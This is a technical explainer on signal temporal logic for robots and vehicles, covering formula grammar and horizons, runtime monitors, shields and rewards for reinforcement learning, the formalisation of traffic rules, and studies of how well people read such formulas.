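# Signal temporal logic for robots and vehicles: specification, robustness, monitoring, shielding and reward

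## What signal temporal logic expresses and how it is used

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities that change over time. An engineer can use it to state that a car must stay below a speed limit for a whole trip, or that a drone must return to a charger at least once every 90 seconds, and a program can then check whether a recording meets the requirement. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004. Their own applications were in electronics, and *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* describes their trials on a flash memory and a DDR2 memory interface. STL suits robots and vehicles for much the same reasons it suited circuits, since the quantities are continuous, the deadlines matter, and the whole system is usually too complicated to prove correct.

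STL builds on two older logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, describes the order in which propositions become true or false, such as a grant eventually following every request. It has no clock, so it can only approximate a deadline by counting steps. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to the operators, so a formula can include "within 2 seconds". To use either logic, someone must first convert measurements into true/false events. STL includes this conversion in the formula. *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties* (Ničković, 2008) describes it as an extension of a close relative of MTL, with numerical predicates that turn continuous signals into true/false ones. This logically small addition keeps the thresholds visible in the formula, and a program can later use them to calculate by how much a requirement held or failed,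 a number called robustness.

### Grammar and meaning

A signal is a real-valued quantity recorded over time, such as speed or distance. A predicate is an inequality on signal values at one instant, such as "gap ≥ 5 m". Every STL formula grows out of predicates by these rules, where μ stands for any predicate and a and b are times with 0 ≤ a ≤ b:

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

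The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and "if A then B", written A → B, abbreviates ¬A ∨ B. It is false only when A is true and B is false. G, F and U read "always", "eventually" and "until". Truth is relative to a moment t:

- A predicate holds at t if the inequality is true of the values at t.
- G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every instant from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at one or more instants from t + a to t + b.
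- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ holds at t if φ₂ holds at some instant t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ₁ holds at every instant strictly between t and t′.

A signal satisfies a formula if the formula holds at t = 0. Time windows are measured from the moment of evaluation, so when an F is nested inside a G, the F's window moves forward with each time the G covers. Maler and Ničković use fewer basic operators, since F[a,b] φ is equivalent to true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ to ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. They also include "since", the past-time counterpart of "until".

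A requirement from circuit design shows how the temporal operators combine. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second half is written "trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)". Placing G inside F requires the signal to get there in time and then stay, whereas swapping the two would require it to keep coming back.

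Authors define the endpoints of "until" differently. The rule above is the strict one of Maler and Ničković. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a closed rule, which also requires φ₁ to hold at t′. A car following another can satisfy "the gap is below 10 m until it is at least 10 m" under the strict rule, but no signal can satisfy it under the closed rule, because the gap would have to be both below 10 m and at least 10 m at t′.

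### A car-following example

One car follows another. Let d be the gap between them in metres, with one sample per second from t = 0 to t = 6:

12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 11, 13

The requirement is

φ = G[0,4]((d < 5) → F[0,2](d ≥ 10))

φ requires that at every moment from 0 to 4 s, if the gap is below 5 m, then it is at least 10 m at some moment within the following 2 s. The gap does not have to stay at or above 10 m afterwards.

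To check φ by hand, evaluate the part inside the G at each of the five moments the G covers.

| t (s) | d (m) | d < 5? | d ≥ 10 at some sample from t to t + 2? | "if … then" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | no | yes | true |
| 1 | 10 | no | yes | true |
| 2 | 7 | no | no (7, 4, 6) | true |
| 3 | 4 | yes | yes (11 at t = 5) | true |
| 4 | 6 | no | yes | true |

All five entries in the last column are true, so the signal satisfies φ. The entry for t = 2 is true even though the gap does not reach 10 m in that window, because the gap at t = 2 is not below 5 m. The gap is below 5 m only at t = 3. If the gap at t = 5 were 9 m instead of 11 m, the entry for t = 3 would be false and the signal would violate φ, because the 13 m gap at t = 6 falls one second after the window ends.

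This verdict applies only to the sampled signal. If the samples are joined by straight lines, the gap drops below 5 m at about t = 2.67 and climbs back to 10 m at t = 4.8, roughly 2.13 s later, so φ is false on the continuous signal. Ničković illustrates how shifting the sampling points can hide a threshold crossing, and his conversion to true/false signals interpolates and adds points where the samples are too sparse. A verdict therefore means little unless the sampling rule is known. In the running example, the seven samples count as the whole signal.

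A paper with "STL" in its title often covers only a fragment of the logic, so a reviewer should also check which part of the grammar a given tool or method accepts. For instance, the grammar of Yüksel and colleagues does not allow an "or" between a predicate and an F inside an outer G. φ has this form, so a user would have to rewrite it before applying their method.

### The horizon

How long must a recording be before φ has a settled answer? The horizon of a formula is how far into the future a signal must be known for that, whatever the signal turns out to be. It follows from the formula alone, working from the inside out:

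- The horizon of a predicate is 0.
- Negation leaves the horizon unchanged, and "and", "or" and "if … then" take the larger of the horizons of their two parts.
- G[a,b] and F[a,b] add b to the horizon of what they contain.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ adds b to the larger of the horizons of φ₁ and φ₂.

In φ, both predicates have horizon 0 and F[0,2](d ≥ 10) has horizon 2. The implication takes the larger of 0 and 2, and the outer G adds 4, for a total of 6 s, so the example needs samples up to t = 6. For a particular signal, the result may be certain earlier. Here it is certain at t = 5, because the gap at t = 4 was not below 5 m and no recovery to 10 m is still required. If the gap had been 6 m at t = 3, 4 m at t = 4 and still below 10 m at t = 5, the result would have depended on the sample at t = 6.

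Evaluating a formula on a recording shorter than its horizon requires a convention. Maler and Ničković require the second part of an "until" to come true before the recording ends, so the condition in an "eventually" must do so too. If the example is cut off after t = 4, φ is false under their rule because the gap of 4 m at t = 3 has not yet recovered, although the full recording satisfies φ. A formula with an unbounded "always", like the circuit requirement above, has no finite horizon, so every verdict of "true" on it depends on such a convention.

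### Controllers, policies and rewards

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In the car-following case, it might read the gap and the speeds once a second and set the throttle and brake. Some controllers are a few lines of arithmetic that an engineer can analyse on paper, and others are large neural networks. When another component supervises a controller and can correct its output, the original controller is called the nominal controller.

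Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. An agent (the learning program) observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives an action for each state or, in many methods, a probability for each possible action. Once trained, a policy can drive the car like any other controller. During training, however, the agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this exploration can lead it to choose harmful ones.

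The reward is the number the agent receives after each action. The designer sets it high for progress and low or negative for trouble. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent that maximizes expected return can accept rare safety violations. Suppose tailgating earns 2 extra points per episode but leads to a violation with a 100-point penalty in one episode out of a hundred. The penalty averages 1 point per episode, so tailgating still raises the expected return.

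### Monitor, shield and reward

A monitor is a program that evaluates φ on a signal and reports the result without changing anything. It can run on a stored recording or alongside the moving car. If the measurements are right, the verdict is right for that run, but it gives no assurance about the next run, in which the car ahead may brake harder. Maler and Ničković treat the system as a black box that produces a finite set of behaviours, and they describe monitoring as an incomplete method that can catch faults without guaranteeing full correctness.

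A shield changes the nominal controller's output when φ would otherwise be violated, so it has to act before the violation occurs. At t = 3 the gap is 4 m and the car has two seconds to open it to 10 m; a shield that waited until t = 5 would be too late. Shields were first attached to conventional reactive systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended them to learning agents. In that paper, the shield is computed before learning starts, from a temporal-logic formula and a coarse model of the environment. It can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and replace only unsafe actions. In either position it should interfere as little as possible.

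A water-tank example shows how a shield acts in advance. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep any new setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill a tank that started at 94 litres. In a simulated driving task, the shielded agent never hit a wall and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still hitting walls at the end of training.

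Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system never violates the formula as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly, and that it cannot guard against a danger its model omits. The shield also has to stay on after training, at least in the version that corrects actions after the agent chooses them, because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

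The original method handles safety properties, which are requirements whose violations always show up within a finite stretch of behaviour. φ is a safety property because any violation is visible by its 6 s horizon. But the method works on finitely many true/false propositions and discrete steps, so applying it to a gap in metres requires further construction.

The third use of the formula is as a reward. The designer scores each training run by whether, or by how much, it satisfied φ, and the agent learns to score well. This is the easiest of the three uses to set up because it needs neither a model of the environment nor a component that overrides commands. It also gives the weakest assurance, because a good score may make satisfaction likely but does not prevent violations early in training. Koenighofer and colleagues stress that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge may choose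 an unsafe action despite penalties in training.

One system can keep these roles separate, as in Yüksel and colleagues' example of a car whose reward encourages a fast trip while an STL formula sets the speed limit and following distance as hard constraints. They tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to monitor a goal region while satisfying G[0,210] F[0,90](at charger 1 ∨ at charger 2), a formula with a horizon of 300 steps, the length of one episode. A correction added to the agent's commands enforced the formula from the first episode on. The satisfaction rate over all of learning was 99.56% on this task and 95.2% on a harder one with two randomly moving targets and a charger. The agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because trips to the charger took time away from the goal.

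These are high rates for an agent that is still learning, though it missed about one time in 21 on the harder task. The misses were mainly late arrivals. When no command within the speed limit can meet the deadline, the method relaxes its constraint. A theorem bounds the resulting delay under the assumed motion and disturbance limits. Detecting such misses requires evaluating the formula separately on every run, so a shielded system still needs a monitor.

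## Turning a safety requirement into a formula

Most safety requirements start as a sentence in ordinary language. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) call such language inherently vague and ambiguous. They report that in engineering practice, either experts write the formula or a program derives it from data. An expert has to choose signals, predicates, an operator pattern and time bounds, then state the assumptions and decide when the formula applies. A mistake in any of these usually still gives a grammatical formula, so the writer gets no warning. A trace, meaning a recorded or invented run of the signals, exposes the mistake if it satisfies the sentence but violates the formula, or vice versa.

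Words that no instrument can measure must be replaced before a requirement can become a formula. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) starts with "never cause a collision in traffic". Whether a car caused a collision is a question of liability, so the paper replaces "cause" with "be in" and requires that the car never be in a collision within the time horizon. The new requirement is stricter. A car that another driver hits from behind while it waits at a red light violates it, even though it did not cause the collision.

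### Signals and units

Each noun left in the sentence needs a signal with a known unit and sampling rate. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tests driving software against Chinese traffic law in simulation and includes tables of its variables, such as speed in km/h, acceleration in m/s² and braking in percent. Some variables are harder to compute. To decide whether a pedestrian with right of way is ahead, the program works out the area in front of the car, looks for a pedestrian in it, and checks how far that pedestrian is from a crosswalk. An error in that calculation can change the verdict even if the formula is correct.

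Even a one-line formula can give the wrong result if its units don't match the data. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules for a learned driver in the video game Mario Kart. The speed limit is G[0,∞](speed < 900), with speed in metres per minute, which is equivalent to 54 km/h. If the same formula were applied to a log in km/h, a car doing 200 km/h would pass.

Time windows also have units. Sun and colleagues count theirs in time steps, whereas other papers use seconds. If the tool counts steps and an engineer raises the sampling rate of the car-following example from one to four samples a second, F[0,2] covers half a second instead of two seconds. The recovery from 4 m to 11 m, which took two seconds, is then too slow to satisfy the formula.

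### Predicates

The next step is to set thresholds. In *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, Baird and Coogan require a signal y to stay within 10% of 1, which takes two predicates, y ≥ 0.9 and y ≤ 1.1. With only y ≤ 1.1, a trace that stays at 0.5 would satisfy the specification. Requiring a car to "stop" also takes a threshold, and Sun and colleagues use speed < 0.5. The predicate speed = 0 would miss a stationary car whose sensor reads 0.1.

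Overlapping thresholds can make part of a formula redundant. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example F[0,10]((speed > 100) ∨ F[0,10](speed > 80)). Any car that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80 at the same moment, so deleting the first predicate doesn't change when the formula is satisfied. The formula probably doesn't express what its writer intended.

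### The operator pattern

Four patterns cover a large share of published requirements.

**Stay within bounds.** The basic form is G over a predicate, often with a condition attached. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, take theirs from an engine controller. The signal is the relative error of the air-fuel ratio, μ = (λ − λref)/λref, where λ is the measured ratio and λref the reference. In power mode the error must stay below 0.2:

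G[τs,T]((mode = power) → |μ| < 0.2)

The rule applies between times τs and T. A common mistake is to write "and" instead of the arrow. The formula then requires the engine to be in power mode throughout that interval, so a run with μ = 0 and one second in normal mode violates it. In the running example, the same mistake gives G[0,4]((d < 5) ∧ F[0,2](d ≥ 10)), which a steady, safe gap of 12 m violates at t = 0.

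The opposite mistake, using an arrow where the formula needs "and", is worse because it hides failures. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed v rises above 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stays there for 20 seconds. One answer was F[0,30]((v > 100) → G[0,20](v > 100)). A parked car satisfies this formula, because the implication is true whenever v > 100 is false. In fact every signal satisfies it, because if v stays above 100 for the first 30 seconds, the G part holds at t = 0. The formula should have "and" in place of the arrow. As a rule of thumb, a condition directly inside G takes an arrow and a condition directly inside F takes "and".

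A requirement to **respond within a deadline** has the form G(trigger → F[0,b] response). The car-following formula φ has this form, and so does the second rule of Sanano and colleagues, which requires a kart that leaves the track to be back on it within 60 steps. A single step on the track is enough, so a kart that drives across the dirt and touches the tarmac once every 60 steps never breaks the rule.

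**Recover and settle.** To rule out such a trace, the writer puts a G inside the F. Baird and Coogan allow y to leave its band for up to two seconds provided that it then stays inside for two seconds:

¬(y in bounds) → F[0,2] G[0,2](y in bounds)

A trace that alternates between 1.0 and 1.2 every second violates this rule but satisfies G[0,2] F[0,2], the version with the operators swapped. Changing the requirement from responding to settling also lengthens the horizon. If φ ended in F[0,2] G[0,2](d ≥ 10), its horizon would be 8 s, and the example's seven samples would no longer be enough to decide whether φ holds, because the gap at t = 7 would matter.

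The engine requirement fixes the settling time instead. When the mode changes from power to normal, |μ| must be below 0.02 throughout the interval from η to ς/2 after the change:

G[τs,T]((mode = power ∧ X(mode = normal)) → G[η,ς/2](|μ| < 0.02))

X, which is not in the STL grammar given earlier, means "at the next step". Wu and colleagues also print a simplified version that drops the settling time η and ends with (|μ| < 0.02) U (mode = power), which is meant to apply the tight limit until power mode returns. As printed, the formula doesn't enforce that limit, because the condition before the arrow requires mode = power at the moment of evaluation. Under the usual definition, this makes the "until" true at once, whatever μ does later. An engine that leaves power mode and runs at |μ| = 0.1 for the rest of the recording therefore satisfies the formula. Wu and colleagues clearly intend the limit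 to apply, since their worked example treats an error of 0.02 or more on leaving power mode as a violation. Putting X in front of the "until" fixes the formula by starting the check one step later, though it then also requires power mode to return at some point.

**Visit periodically.** This pattern puts G outside F. The drone-like agent of Yüksel and colleagues has to satisfy G[0,210] F[0,90](at a charger). Dokhanchi and colleagues call the GF form "oscillation" and the FG form "stabilization". An agent that touches a charger at steps 0, 80, 160 and 240 satisfies the GF formula but violates the FG formula, F[0,210] G[0,90](at a charger). An agent that parks at a charger from step 0 to step 90 and never returns satisfies the FG formula but violates the GF formula.

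### Time bounds

Small differences in English phrasing show whether a period is measured from time 0 or from a later moment. In two of the tasks that Dokhanchi and colleagues set their subjects, one requirement is for an engine speed "within 30 seconds from time 0" and the other is for an engine speed "from that point on, for the next 30 seconds". Only the second needs a nested window. The first is ambiguous, though, because "within 30 seconds" could mean at some moment or at every moment. Dokhanchi and colleagues formalise it with G ("always"), which means at every moment.

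A writer who reads nested windows as clock times tends to pull the formula apart. In the running example this gives

F[0,4](d < 5) → F[0,2](d ≥ 10)

where both windows start at t = 0. On the trace 12, 10, 7, 4, 4, 4, 4, the gap never recovers and φ is false. The flattened formula is true, because the gap was 12 m at the start. A subject in the study flattened a three-stage requirement in the same way. The task was roughly: if the speed passes 80, and the engine speed then passes 4000 within 20 seconds, the vehicle must stay above 100 for the next 30 seconds. The answer joined three "eventually" formulas with "and", so a car that never passes 80 violates it although the requirement asks nothing of that car.

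The misreading can also go in the other direction. Yüksel and colleagues write F[150,180] G[0,10](at target 2) for an agent that must reach a target between steps 150 and 180 and stay for 10 steps. Someone thinking in clock times might write the inner part as G[150,190]. Those numbers count from the moment of arrival, so the stay would begin at step 300 at the earliest, and the horizon would be 370 steps in a 300-step episode. Computing the horizon by hand reveals the error. The same arithmetic gives the end of the outer window for a periodic visit. With 300 steps and an inner window of 90, the last full inner window starts at step 210.

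It is easy to set a deadline wrong by one sample. In the running example, the gap takes two seconds to recover, from t = 3 to t = 5, so the signal satisfies the requirement with F[0,2] but violates it with F[0,1], whose window closes at t = 4. The mistake often comes from counting samples instead of the steps between them, since F[0,2] spans two steps but covers three samples. The charger formula is also a little looser than its description of a visit within every 90 steps suggests. A window from t to t + 90 contains 91 samples, so visits at steps 0, 91, 182 and 273 satisfy it. A good test of any deadline uses two traces, one that responds on the last permitted sample and one that responds a sample later.

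### Legal words that need a number

Traffic law is hard to turn into formulas because legislators write for people with common sense. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe the rules as fuzzy and not well defined. Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations, on traffic lights, shows how much detail a formula has to add. Sun and colleagues translated it into a language based on STL. The table gives the main clauses in simplified form. Speeds are in km/h and windows are in time steps; the paper gives no unit for distances.

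| Situation and legal wording | Formula, inside an outer G | Added by the formula's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Green: vehicles "are allowed to pass" | line or junction within 2, nobody with priority ahead → F[0,2](speed > 0.5) | distance 2, deadline 2, speed 0.5 |
| Yellow, line crossed: vehicles "can continue to pass" | car at the line → F[0,2](speed > 0.5) | deadline 2, speed 0.5 |
| Yellow, line not crossed: no explicit wording | line within 3.5 but not reached → F[0,3](speed < 0.5) | distance 3.5, deadline 3, speed 0.5 |
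| Red: vehicles "are prohibited from passing" | line or junction within 2, not turning right → F[0,3](speed < 0.5) | distance 2, deadline 3, speed 0.5 |

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the article does not state how quickly a car should move, and they let the user change the deadline. Their formula also obliges a car to continue on yellow, where the law only permits it, and this is a larger addition than the numbers. The obligation has some practical value, because in one test their tool generated, the car reached the line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed on red. But a car that waits at the line on yellow and harms nobody now counts as breaking the law. The red clause is too lenient. It requires a low speed within three steps but does not specify where, so a car that crosses the line on red and halts in the middle of the junction two steps later satisfies it.

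Sun and colleagues examined 60 rules, of which they could express 57 as formulas and test 24 in their simulator. They could not express Article 65, for example, which tells drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff.

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) requires a gap that is "generally" "large enough" to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe how legal experts interpreted "large enough" in terms of a stopping distance, which depends on speed, braking distance and the driver's reaction time. *SanDRA* (2025), which formalises the same rule in a version of LTL for finite recordings, makes the threshold a function of both cars' speeds once someone has supplied a reaction time. The result is a single predicate, gap > d_safe, whose threshold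 changes with those speeds, whereas the threshold in φ is fixed at 5 m.

An engineer could borrow a ready-made threshold instead. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving-safety rules, and calls it an advanced and robust measure. But Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that the RSS rules have no legal basis, so keeping the RSS distance does not show that a car obeys the StVO. They also note that only two of the earlier formalisations they list took account of court decisions and lawyers' feedback.

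### Assumptions about the environment

"Generally" was harder to formalize than "large enough" because it stands for all the exceptions. The workshop proceedings mention one exception, cars setting off after waiting in traffic, and give a partial definition that leaves out convoys and speeds of 10 m/s or less. They also split the rule into two versions, one that detects definite violations and one that detects definite compliance, so doubtful cases remain undecided.

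The running formula has the same gap. Two cars standing 4 m apart at a traffic light produce the trace 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, which violates φ although nothing dangerous is happening. Adding the follower's speed to the condition, as in (d < 5 ∧ v > 10) → F[0,2](d ≥ 10), removes the false alarm. The green-light clause in the table also lacks such an assumption. It makes an exception for vehicles with priority but not for broken-down ones, so a car that sensibly waits behind a broken-down vehicle violates the clause.

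Other assumptions concern what the rest of the world may do. Suppose both cars are travelling at the same motorway speed with 4 m between them. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the follower has to brake at 3 m/s² to widen the gap by 6 m in two seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², the follower has to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. No controller can then satisfy φ from that moment, so the violation is not the controller's fault. Yüksel and colleagues explicitly assume a maximum speed for the agent and for each moving target, a bound on disturbances, and a starting position from which the agent can meet every deadline.

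An engineer can write such a limit A into the formula as A → φ. The formula is then true whenever the car ahead brakes harder than A allows, even if the cars collide. This is called vacuous satisfaction. Evaluating A and φ separately and reporting both is safer.

### One evaluation or many

φ and the charger formula each carry their own outer G, so one evaluation at time 0 is enough. Baird and Coogan's recovery rule has none. They require it to hold at every time step, which has the same effect as an outer G without an end. Anyone who copies the formula and evaluates it only once gets a check on the first sample: a trace that starts at 1.0, jumps to 5 and stays there passes, because y was in bounds at t = 0. Without its outer G, φ would likewise accept any trace that starts with a 12 m gap, including one that ends in a crash.

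Evaluating other formulas too often can change what they require. Sanano and colleagues use F[0,1100](lap finished) to require a lap within 1,100 steps of the start. If a program checks this at every step of a long run, and the signal is true only at the moment the kart crosses the line, the kart has to complete a lap at least about every 1,100 steps. The extra checks change nothing if the signal stays true after the first lap. Whoever writes the formula therefore has to know both how the signal behaves and when the program evaluates the formula.

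### Requirements nobody wrote down

A formula can be written correctly and still omit part of what its writer wanted. In Baird and Coogan's first demonstration, y starts at 1.1, spends two seconds at 2.1 and returns to 1.1 for two seconds. This trace satisfies the formula, which limits how long an excursion lasts but not how large it is. A later example adds a clause about size, which they describe as applying if y "exceeds 1.3 for two seconds or more in the past". Under the formula, y may not exceed 1.3 now if it was 1.3 or more at any moment at least two seconds ago, although the description sounds like a condition on duration. Two peaks of 1.4, five seconds apart and each shorter than two seconds, therefore violate the formula.

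The most common omission is a requirement to make progress. Without one, a follower that parks and lets the other car drive away satisfies φ forever. Sanano and colleagues prevent this in their game with a lap deadline, but the deadline conflicts with their speed limit, so they had to relax the penalty for slow laps when they retrained the driver to respect the limit.

Halder and colleagues face the same conflict when a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and a car has to leave the lane to make progress. They list progress as a separate requirement and rank all the requirements, with avoiding collisions above returning to the lane and returning to the lane above progress. In their illustration, the winning path passes the obstacle and returns to the lane. It beats the path that gets furthest without a collision, because that path never returns.

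## Checking that the formula says what was meant

People usually check a formula by asking a colleague to read it, but the few experiments on how well people read temporal logic suggest that this is a weak check. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic formulas interpretable, found that none had tested the claim on human readers, and then ran a test themselves.

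### How well people read formulas

Sixty-two adults judged formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case had a starting position and an STL formula that limited blue's plans, and participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the formula wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses. The formula appeared in symbols, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

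Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the 60 formulas were valid.

Participants answered correctly more than half the time for valid formulas, but less than half the time for formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop looking once they find one winning plan. For a safety requirement, this error is dangerous because the reader approves a formula that allows an unsafe run. Participants' confidence differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between right and wrong answers, so it was not a useful sign of accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether or not they were right.

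The format had no detectable effect on accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Complexity had no detectable effect either, but the formulas only ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, so this is little evidence about longer ones. The game was also new to everyone, and only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, so an engineer who has worked on one vehicle for years may well do better.

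*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice with examples helps. In a similar game, 55 adults judged ten formulas each. A control group only answered, while the others first had to draw either three winning trajectories to support the answer "valid" or a single losing one to support "invalid". For some of them, a monitor rejected any trajectory that violated the formula. Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% with drawing alone and 67% with drawing and the monitor. These differences were not statistically significant, even though drawing nearly doubled the time people spent. The overall accuracy of 65% does not show an improvement on the earlier 45%, because this study offered only two answers and guessing would score 50%.

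The drawings show where people went wrong. When a formula allowed a loss, the people who missed this were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied the formula. They understood the constraints well enough to draw good trajectories, but they did not find one that satisfied the formula and still lost. One participant used the better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

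Translating between English and logic causes errors of its own. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied these errors for LTL over two years. The study collected questions and typical wrong answers from 90 students, then used the most revealing questions with 57 more students, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When participants turned English into a formula, 47% of the answers from each student group and 28% of the researchers' answers were wrong. When they turned a formula into English, the error rates were 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought at least once that "x until y" could hold even if y never happened.

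LTL has no thresholds or time bounds, so these figures don't cover the mistakes with units and windows described in the previous section. The readers did better than those of Siu and colleagues, but their task, putting a formula into English, is easier than working out everything the formula permits. A reviewer could paraphrase φ perfectly without noticing that it permits a crash.

### Traces with known verdicts

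The trace 12, 12, 12, 9, 6, 3, 0 satisfies φ even though it ends with the two cars touching, because the outer "always" covers only the moments up to t = 4, when the gap is still 6 m. You can find this trace quickly with the strategy of the participant who imagined a robot trying to get caught. Here, that means imagining a driver who wants to hit the car ahead and has to obey only φ.

A more systematic version is to write a set of short traces, decide from the original sentence whether each should pass, and only then evaluate the formula on them. Someone who sees the formula's verdict first can easily talk themselves into agreeing with it.

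| Gap from t = 0 to t = 6 (m) | Situation | Should it pass? | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 11, 13 | recovers on the last permitted sample | yes | true |
| 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 9, 13 | recovers one sample late | no | false |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | both cars wait at a light | yes | false |
| 12, 12, 12, 9, 6, 3, 0 | drifts into the car ahead | no | true |
| 12, 4, 10, 4, 10, 4, 10 | closes up and drops back repeatedly | undecided | true |

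φ gives the wrong verdict on two of these five traces. Adding "∧ G[0,6](d > 0)" rules out the crash without lengthening the 6 s horizon, while the wait at the light needs a speed signal. The last trace raises a question about the requirement itself, since the sentence permits this driving and a safety engineer might not. It is worth keeping all the traces and running them again after every change to the formula.

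Software can generate some of the traces. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates and plots example signals for a formula so that its writer can check whether it means what they intended. The researchers who wrote the paper's driving formulas used it to refine their drafts and found it helpful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

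### Satisfiability and consistency

Hand-made traces only cover cases that somebody thought of, but a solver can search all possible signals. A formula is satisfiable if at least one signal makes it true, and a set of formulas is consistent if one signal makes them all true. If a set is inconsistent, no controller can meet it, however it is trained or shielded.

Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, give a pair of railway requirements on an angle a:

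G[3,50] F[5,20](a ≥ 80)

G[10,60]((a ≥ 80) → G[20,40](a < 60))

Each is easy to satisfy alone. A constant angle of 100 satisfies the first, and a constant angle of 0 satisfies the second. Together they are impossible, as a short argument shows:

1. At t = 5, the first formula requires a ≥ 80 at some step s from 10 to 25.
2. The second formula then requires a < 60 from s + 20 to s + 40.
3. At t = s + 15, which lies between 25 and 40, the first formula requires a ≥ 80 somewhere from s + 20 to s + 35. This contradicts step 2.

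Few reviewers would notice this by reading. Melani and colleagues detect such conflicts by building a tree in which each node holds a time and a list of formulas still to be satisfied. A G adds its inner formula to the list for the current moment. An F splits the branch in two, with its inner formula holding now in one and later in the other. When nothing more can be expanded, the method moves to the next time step. It rejects a branch if the inequalities at one moment contradict each other or if an F's window closes with its inner formula still unmet. It accepts a branch once no temporal operators remain. If it rejects every branch, the set is inconsistent.

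Moving one step at a time would be slow for long windows, so the method also skips times when nothing changes. In G[0,10](x > 5) ∧ F[0,11](x < 0), for example, x < 0 contradicts x > 5 at time 0, so the F cannot be satisfied yet. This holds until the G's window ends, so the method goes straight to time 10. At time 11 the G no longer applies and x < 0 is possible, so the method accepts the branch. It also produces a satisfying signal, such as x = 6 at times 0 to 10 and x = −1 at time 11.

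Melani and colleagues prove that the tree method gives the right answer for sampled signals and bounded time windows. It doesn't cover what happens between samples, and in the worst case its memory use grows exponentially with the size of the formula. They compared it with an older approach that writes out constraints for every time step and passes them to a general-purpose solver. The tree method was faster on eight of the nine requirement sets in their results and slower on the railway set, at 0.24 seconds against 0.14. For 37 satellite requirements with a horizon of 13,799 steps, it finished in 1.9 seconds, while the older approach had not finished after 120 seconds. For 31 requirements from an aerospace company, it took 4.9 seconds and the older approach took 14.6. Without jumps, the tree method ran out of time on both of these sets. Melani and colleagues re-implemented the older approach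 themselves, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution, but a few dozen real requirements can clearly be checked in seconds.

Three of the requirement sets were inconsistent. Melani and colleagues adapted most of their sets from earlier publications, and some contradictions may come from combining requirements that nobody meant to hold at the same time.

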